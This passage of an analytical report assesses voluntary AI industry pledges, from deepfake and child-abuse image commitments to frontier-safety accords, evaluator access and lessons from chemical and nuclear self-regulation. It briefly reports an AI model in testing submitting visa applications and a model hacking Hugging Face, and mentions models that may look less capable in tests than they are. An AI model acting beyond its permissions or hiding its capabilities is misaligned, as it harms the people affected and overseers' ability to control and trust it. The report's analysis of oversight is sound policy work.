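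This is Thorn's own account of its influence, and many other organisations contributed to the code. The principles and the code are similar, but many child-protection groups were making similar demands in those years, so the code might have looked much the same if the eleven companies had never signed the principles.

### Where the law failed

Election deepfakes are the clearest case in which law has not replaced a voluntary pledge. *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 US states had passed laws on AI in political advertising by June 2026. New Mexico and Mississippi require a label on AI-made advertisements, Maryland and Texas prohibit media meant to deceive voters, and Montana lets a candidate sue over a deepfake.

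Courts have since struck down several of these laws. In a narrow ruling in September 2026, a federal judge found that Montana's law infringed political speech. Courts had earlier rejected laws in California and Hawaii because they made no exception for satire. Mills reports that campaigns disclose their use of AI inconsistently even where such laws remain in force.

The First Amendment limits what governments may forbid but leaves companies free to set rules for their own products. X or Google can refuse to carry a fake video of a candidate that a state could not ban. This is the best argument for voluntary pledges in this area, and it makes the accord's expiry more regrettable. It is also a reason the signatories' promise to take care with satire was sensible as well as self-protective.

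Laws on nudify tools can run into the same trouble. Minnesota banned the tools, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who despises the apps, thought xAI had a good case because the state had borrowed a definition of "intimate parts" that includes the inner thigh and had not limited the ban to images made without consent. According to a later Techdirt post, a judge ruled against xAI in September, holding in part that a company that waits almost three months to sue can't claim irreparable harm. That seems to leave the free-speech question open. The EU's text avoids both of Masnick's objections by requiring realism, an identifiable person and a lack of consent.

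In April 2026, a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules, which protect the confidentiality of messages, expired before legislators had agreed on a replacement. The exemption had allowed companies to scan messages for CSAM. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue to detect and report CSAM voluntarily, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap pledge to continue voluntary CSAM detection* (2026), and pressed policymakers for a new framework.

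Child-protection groups could fairly describe this as companies keeping a pledge after the law lapsed, while privacy advocates could fairly object that four companies had announced they would keep reading private messages without the legal basis that had permitted it. The episode also shows that a voluntary practice is vulnerable when it depends on a legal permission that expires unless renewed.

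The Fourth Amendment gives the US an unusual reason to keep this kind of scanning voluntary. It restricts searches by the government, but courts generally accept evidence that a company found by its own choice. If the government makes a company search, a defendant can argue that the company was acting as its agent and needed a warrant. In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn argued that the FTC had created this risk in its settlement with the pornography company Aylo, which it accused of doing little to block CSAM. Her headline's claim that accused offenders "will walk free" is a prediction, but the legal risk is serious, and legislators who want to make the child-safety principles binding in the US would have to write the law to avoid this problem.

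### Whether conduct changed

There is only early and mixed evidence that companies behaved differently once a duty was binding. The strongest comes from Britain, where several high-risk services began installing StopNCII's system only under the new rules on matching, while others blocked British visitors instead.

In the US, sites have at least built the reporting forms. Playboy has a page, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, that asks for the same four things the Act lists, although Playboy mostly publishes its own material and so might not be covered. The existence of these forms doesn't show that they work. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 victims, conducted before the duty began, who described platforms' reporting processes as hostile, opaque and ineffective. Thirteen people are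 too few to estimate how often reporting fails, but a second round of interviews, or a repeat of the Michigan test, would show whether anything beyond the forms had changed.

On 3 December, a day after the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too early to judge the ban, but the site operators had known the date since July, and a fine based on turnover does little to deter a company that hides its owner and address.

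Regulators may have to go through the companies that provide infrastructure to sites dedicated to abusive content. A study reported in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) found that Cloudflare, Google and Proton were among the dominant providers. The Take It Down Act requires the sites, not these providers, to remove content, but Google could act voluntarily as a signatory of the child-safety principles.

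### Preparation or delay

For intimate images and child abuse, the dates give little support to the suspicion that companies signed pledges to delay legislation. Congress passed the Take It Down Act within about a year of the child-safety principles, and by then StopNCII had been running for more than three years. Regulators then used what the voluntary schemes had built. Without StopNCII, the FTC and Ofcom would have had no shared list for adults' images to point companies to.

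The EU ban looks more like a response to failure, because legislators don't usually ask for enforcement tools when they think providers are dealing with the problem. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the amendment, said it gave regulators "the tools to act if providers do not address" systems that violate people's rights, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

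Pledges may more plausibly have delayed legislation on elections, since Congress still hasn't passed a general law on AI in campaigns almost three years after the accord. But more than 30 states have passed laws anyway, and the First Amendment explains the lack of a federal law at least as well as the accord does.

The prospect of a law can also delay a pledge, as it did when Mistral AI held back parts of its child-safety work to wait for the AI Act.

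## What the record shows about voluntary commitments on catastrophic AI risk

Several companies that signed the media pledges have also made promises about catastrophic risks, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon, breaks into critical computer networks or escapes its developers' control. Examples from abusive media are weak evidence about these promises, because a result in one field applies to another only if the same causes are present in both. This is true both of Grok, which sceptics of self-regulation can cite as a warning, and of the images Bing blocked through StopNCII, which supporters can cite.

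A careful comparison names the features that produced the result and checks whether each of them is present in the new case. These mattered most for the media pledges:

| Feature | Effect on the media pledges | Pledges on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Companies decide what they owe | Outsiders could rarely prove a breach | Present: each company sets its own risk thresholds |
| Nobody outside checks the reports | Scores measured disclosure, not conduct | Changing: evaluators have begun work inside two companies |
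| Important firms stay out | Grok and Hugging Face fell outside the child-safety principles | Present |
| All members do the same task | StopNCII was the easiest scheme to check | Absent |
| Somebody can impose a cost | Payment companies changed Civitai within days | Partly present, through governments |
| Outsiders can see failures | Researchers could count Grok's public images | Weaker: most testing happens inside the companies |
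| Harm builds up image by image | Partial compliance still helped | Often absent |

### Scores on the 2023 commitments

The White House commitments of 2023 covered both AI-generated media and dangerous capabilities, so the two can be compared within a single pledge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with wording taken directly from the pledge. It gives each of the 16 companies a point for every indicator that the company's own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

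Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. About half of the combinations earned a point in the final scoring, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was roughly midway between that level and perfect agreement, and they blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

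Of the eight commitments, companies scored highest on watermarks and other provenance signals for media, with an average of 92.2 per cent. Half of the companies made no image or audio models, and most of them got full marks because they had nothing to label. The other eight still averaged 83.9 per cent. Six of those eight sat on the steering committee of the coalition behind Content Credentials, so they had a shared standard to follow, and anyone could inspect their files.

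Companies did much worse on the commitments closest to catastrophic risk. They averaged 17 per cent on protecting model weights from theft. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but only five companies scored above zero and none scored above 66.7, so the average can't exceed 21.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for every danger the commitments listed, including biological and nuclear threats, and only those two documented a private channel for sharing information with the government. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

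Some of this difference comes from the method, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The scorers were also generous in places. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and NCMEC, even though encryption on its services prevents the detection of some abuse.

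The scores do not show that signing changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the eight that joined two months later averaged 44.6 per cent, a gap the researchers attribute to the first group's existing business practices. It was also hard to separate the effect of the child-safety principles from what companies were already doing. The researchers suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, and that the report also make clear what they would have done anyway.

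### The Seoul commitments and the promise to stop

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

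This pledge was stronger than the election accord because it required each company to publish a safety policy by a set date and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below set thresholds. However, each company chose its own thresholds. Publication is the easiest part to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That was fewer than had signed, so some signatories had missed the deadline.

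Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June on 37 indicators. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Signed in Seoul | Signed White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
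| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Yes, as Zhipu AI | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral AI | F | F | Yes | No |

Signing the Seoul commitments did not reliably predict a company's grade, because signatories received both the highest and the lowest of the nine grades. Z.ai clearly breached its commitment, as it still had not published a framework 16 months after the deadline. The reviewers urged Mistral AI to publish a full framework.

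The grades warrant some caution. The institute gave credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which the institute lists among its projects. A careful company could reasonably decline to sign that statement. Reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers agreed.

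Changes over time are more informative because the indicators stayed largely the same. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, whose reviewers found that practice fell far short of emerging standards. Of the eight companies in both editions, four had a lower grade by summer 2026 and only Meta had a higher one.

The most serious finding comes from the Future of Life Institute, which reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own as models approached their red lines. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The 2024 Seoul commitments have no such exception, so a company that will pause only if its rivals do is promising less than it did then.

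That does not prove that any of the four broke the pledge. A company can keep it as long as its safeguards hold the risk below its threshold, and the company itself normally decides whether they do. Companies can also argue that pausing alone would let a less careful rival take the lead. This argument has some force, but it is strongest when a model is both dangerous and valuable, which is when the promise to stop was supposed to matter.

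### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and six companies signed a new pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on 29 September 2026. Trump posted it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the draft accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, although their heads attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it and both companies had signed in Seoul.

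The one-page accord has four points. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team with the power to check that the controls work. An independent external auditor would assess the controls, and a committee of each company's board would review the auditors' reports.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* summarises the first point in unusually firm terms, saying the controls are meant to "ensure" that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Read strictly, this means a company fails whenever one of its models breaks into a system without permission, but a more generous reading is that it fails only if it never built controls meant to prevent this. Many of the commitments in the election accord were too weak for this question to arise.

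The signatories set no timetable until December, when a White House task force agreed on dates with them. Stan (2026) listed the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who runs it and whether it can stop a release |
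| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, terms of payment and right to publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Confirmation that it met and what it reviewed |

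These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, but some of the promises require little. Companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on 31 December and keep its promise without ever receiving a report. Each company would also apparently choose its own auditor, which the Brennan Center's proposal for a common pool was meant to avoid.

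The same promise requires more of some companies than of others. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so forming one by the end of the year would be a real change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have safety teams and need only show that those teams have enough authority. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they pledged.

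Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported no mechanism for enforcing it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories acknowledged that turning the steps into law might make sense over time. Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a route to a self-regulatory standard but thought it left questions open, in a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute titled *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

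Officials have started to act on incidents. An Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), and this prompted the task force's first action. The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). None of the media pledges had a government body asking for reports as problems occurred, though it is unclear what the task force could do to a company that did not report an incident.

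Other agreements are harder to judge. An executive order in June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with developers of the most capable models, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies and the government agreed on a voluntary framework in August, but that officials kept the rules private and smaller developers were unhappy. Because the rules are private, outsiders can't judge whether companies have followed them.

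### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on British-American relations, drafted the principles. Signatories promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles also cover prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment.

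It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Their reported wording resembles the election accord's goals more than its commitments, because a company can claim to be acting with prudence whatever it does. The principles may be useful mainly because employees, journalists and shareholders can quote them back to the companies.

They do include Microsoft, which had not signed the White House accord. But the larger group's promise is still weaker than the firm one that six companies made.

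### Evaluators inside the companies

Other developments in autumn 2026 are better evidence for self-regulation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

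No signatory of the three media schemes is known to have accepted anything comparable. Thorn had only the information that companies chose to give it. An embedded evaluator may be able to read internal documents, question staff and notice a test the company did not mention.

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations set out what would make such arrangements credible in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the companies, and take no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted each company to bring in several organisations with different expertise, and evaluators to disclose their methods and access. Thorn would probably fail the condition on other business because it supplies some signatories.

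By the letter's standards, OpenAI does better on the number of evaluators, and Anthropic seems to give METR more freedom to publish than it gives its other evaluators. METR works with both companies, so the two arrangements are not fully independent checks on each other. Both are voluntary, so either company can normally end its arrangement, though a sudden end would be worth reporting.

OpenAI also abandoned an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own safety tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Withholding a finished model from paying customers costs far more than publishing a policy, so this is among the best evidence that a company's internal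 standards can constrain it.

OpenAI halted the rollout the day before the signing, so the accord can't be credited with the decision. The case also shows only what OpenAI did when a model failed the company's own standards, and outsiders still can't tell whether those standards were strict enough. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI made the opposite choice in another case, when it did not act on concerns about model security that staff had raised months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face.

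### What the chemical industry's programme achieved

Other industries have tried self-regulation for much longer. The best-known test concerns Responsible Care, a programme that the main trade association of American chemical companies launched in the late 1980s. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the industry's reputation. Members agreed to follow codes on pollution, safety and relations with local communities.

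In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) asked whether members then polluted less than comparable non-members. Optimists expected shared norms and pressure from other members to improve everyone's conduct, while sceptics expected some companies to enjoy the programme's reputation without doing the work. King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of toxic chemical releases from US plants, for 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business, then compared members' and non-members' rates of improvement.

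Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. At that time, the programme had no effective penalty for members that fell short, and companies could benefit from its reputation whether or not they followed the codes.

A single programme without sanctions can't show what sanctions would have achieved. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that they tended to attract heavier polluters unless they had explicit sanctions for bad conduct. That supports King and Lenox, though four programmes are a small sample.

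Later research found worse results on pollution but better results on safety. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, accounted for companies choosing whether to join and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants of non-members. Their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds.

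A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while people outside the plant suffer most of the harm from legal pollution. If so, voluntary programmes work better for harms that fall on the company itself. AI developers would be more likely to keep promises to prevent the theft of their models, or damage to their systems by agents, than promises to prevent fake nudes of strangers. A catastrophe falls somewhere between these cases, because it would hurt the developer badly but hurt other people far more.

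These studies were possible only because a US law made plants report their emissions whether or not they had joined. No equivalent record exists for dangerous AI capabilities or deepfakes. If governments required all developers to report the same tests and incidents, researchers could check whether signatories did better.

American nuclear power offers a more encouraging example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, credited it with much of the improvement in safety that followed. One bad accident could have ended the whole industry, so each operator had a reason to care about the others' safety. But operators also faced the institute's inspections, chief executives saw how their plants compared with others, and a federal regulator could close a plant.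 The AI companies face a similar shared risk and are starting to accept outside inspectors, but no comparable regulator licenses them.

### When one failure is enough

Suppose ten companies sign a pledge, and each keeps it in a given year with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. On average, about 5 per cent of conduct falls short. The chance that at least one company fails is much higher:

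1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40 per cent.

To bring the chance of at least one company failing down to 5 per cent, each company would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of complying. The 40 per cent figure assumes that the companies fail independently. If a shared cause, such as a flaw common to their tests, made them all fail together, the chance of any failure would be only 5 per cent, but every failure would involve all ten.

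Average compliance is the better measure for pledges against abusive images, because victims are better off when nine of ten platforms remove what they promised to remove than when none do. But when a single company's failure can cause the harm, the other nine keeping their promises doesn't undo it.

Not every breach leads to disaster, however. The yearly chance of at least one disaster depends heavily on how likely a breach is to cause one, so the table gives that chance under three assumptions.

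| Chance that a company's breach leads to disaster | Ten companies, none complying | Ten companies, each 95% likely to comply | The same ten, plus one that never complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| 10% | 65% | 4.9% | 14% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

In the bottom two rows, the pledge removes more than nine tenths of the risk. So a voluntary commitment that companies mostly keep can be well worth having even when the possible harm is catastrophic. In the top row, one company outside the pledge cancels all the benefit. When a single breach is more dangerous, it matters more that the pledge covers every developer, and an average score is less informative.

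Real pledges fall short of this example in both compliance and coverage. Companies scored an average of 53 per cent on the 2023 commitments, not 95, although the score measures disclosure and is only a rough guide to compliance. The White House accord leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every developer outside the United States. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledges that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

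Open-weight models make the problem worse because a developer can't recall one after release, as Stability AI found with Stable Diffusion 1.5. If 1,000 people try to misuse a downloaded model and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral AI publish open-weight models. All four received a D- or an F in the summer index, and none signed the White House accord. Open release makes pledges easier to check, because researchers can download a model and test it without the company's permission. But if they find a dangerous ability, anyone else who has downloaded the model already has access to it.

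### Reasons for more and less confidence

One advantage of pledges on catastrophic risk over the media pledges is that only a few companies can build the most capable models, while fake nudes can come from thousands of small sites and apps. Six signatures therefore cover a much larger share of the problem than eleven did for the child-safety principles, at least until cheaper models catch up.

Governments and investors are also paying closer attention. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, according to Duball, and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. A company that expects to be sued or regulated after a disaster has reason to prevent one, whether or not it has signed a pledge.

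That self-interest may not be strong enough. A company that releases first keeps all the extra revenue, while most of the harm from a catastrophe falls on other people, and the damages may exceed what the company could ever pay. Companies' retreat from promises to pause even if competitors don't suggests that they feel this pressure. Developers of image generators also faced competition, but they lost little by refusing to produce fake election memos. A company that withholds its most capable model could lose its position in the market.

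Feedback on catastrophic risk is also much rarer than on abusive media, where researchers studying Grok had millions of failures to count. If ten developers went five years without a catastrophe, those 50 company-years would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly risk of nearly 6 per cent for each company. In Cumming's announcement of the 2025 index, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asked for proof that the yearly risk of losing control was one in a hundred million, the standard he attributed to nuclear reactors. Showing that from a clean record alone would take about 300 million company-years.

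So the evidence has to come from tests and near misses, and these tests are harder than asking an image generator for a fake memo. An outsider can see that a picture is deceptive, but it takes specialists to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon, and they can't safely publish the most worrying answers. A model may also seem less capable than it is because the testers did not draw out what it can do. Most of the companies' evidence on dangerous capabilities still comes from tests they designed and ran themselves. Embedded evaluators can improve on that if they see failed tests as well as passed ones, and near misses that never became public.
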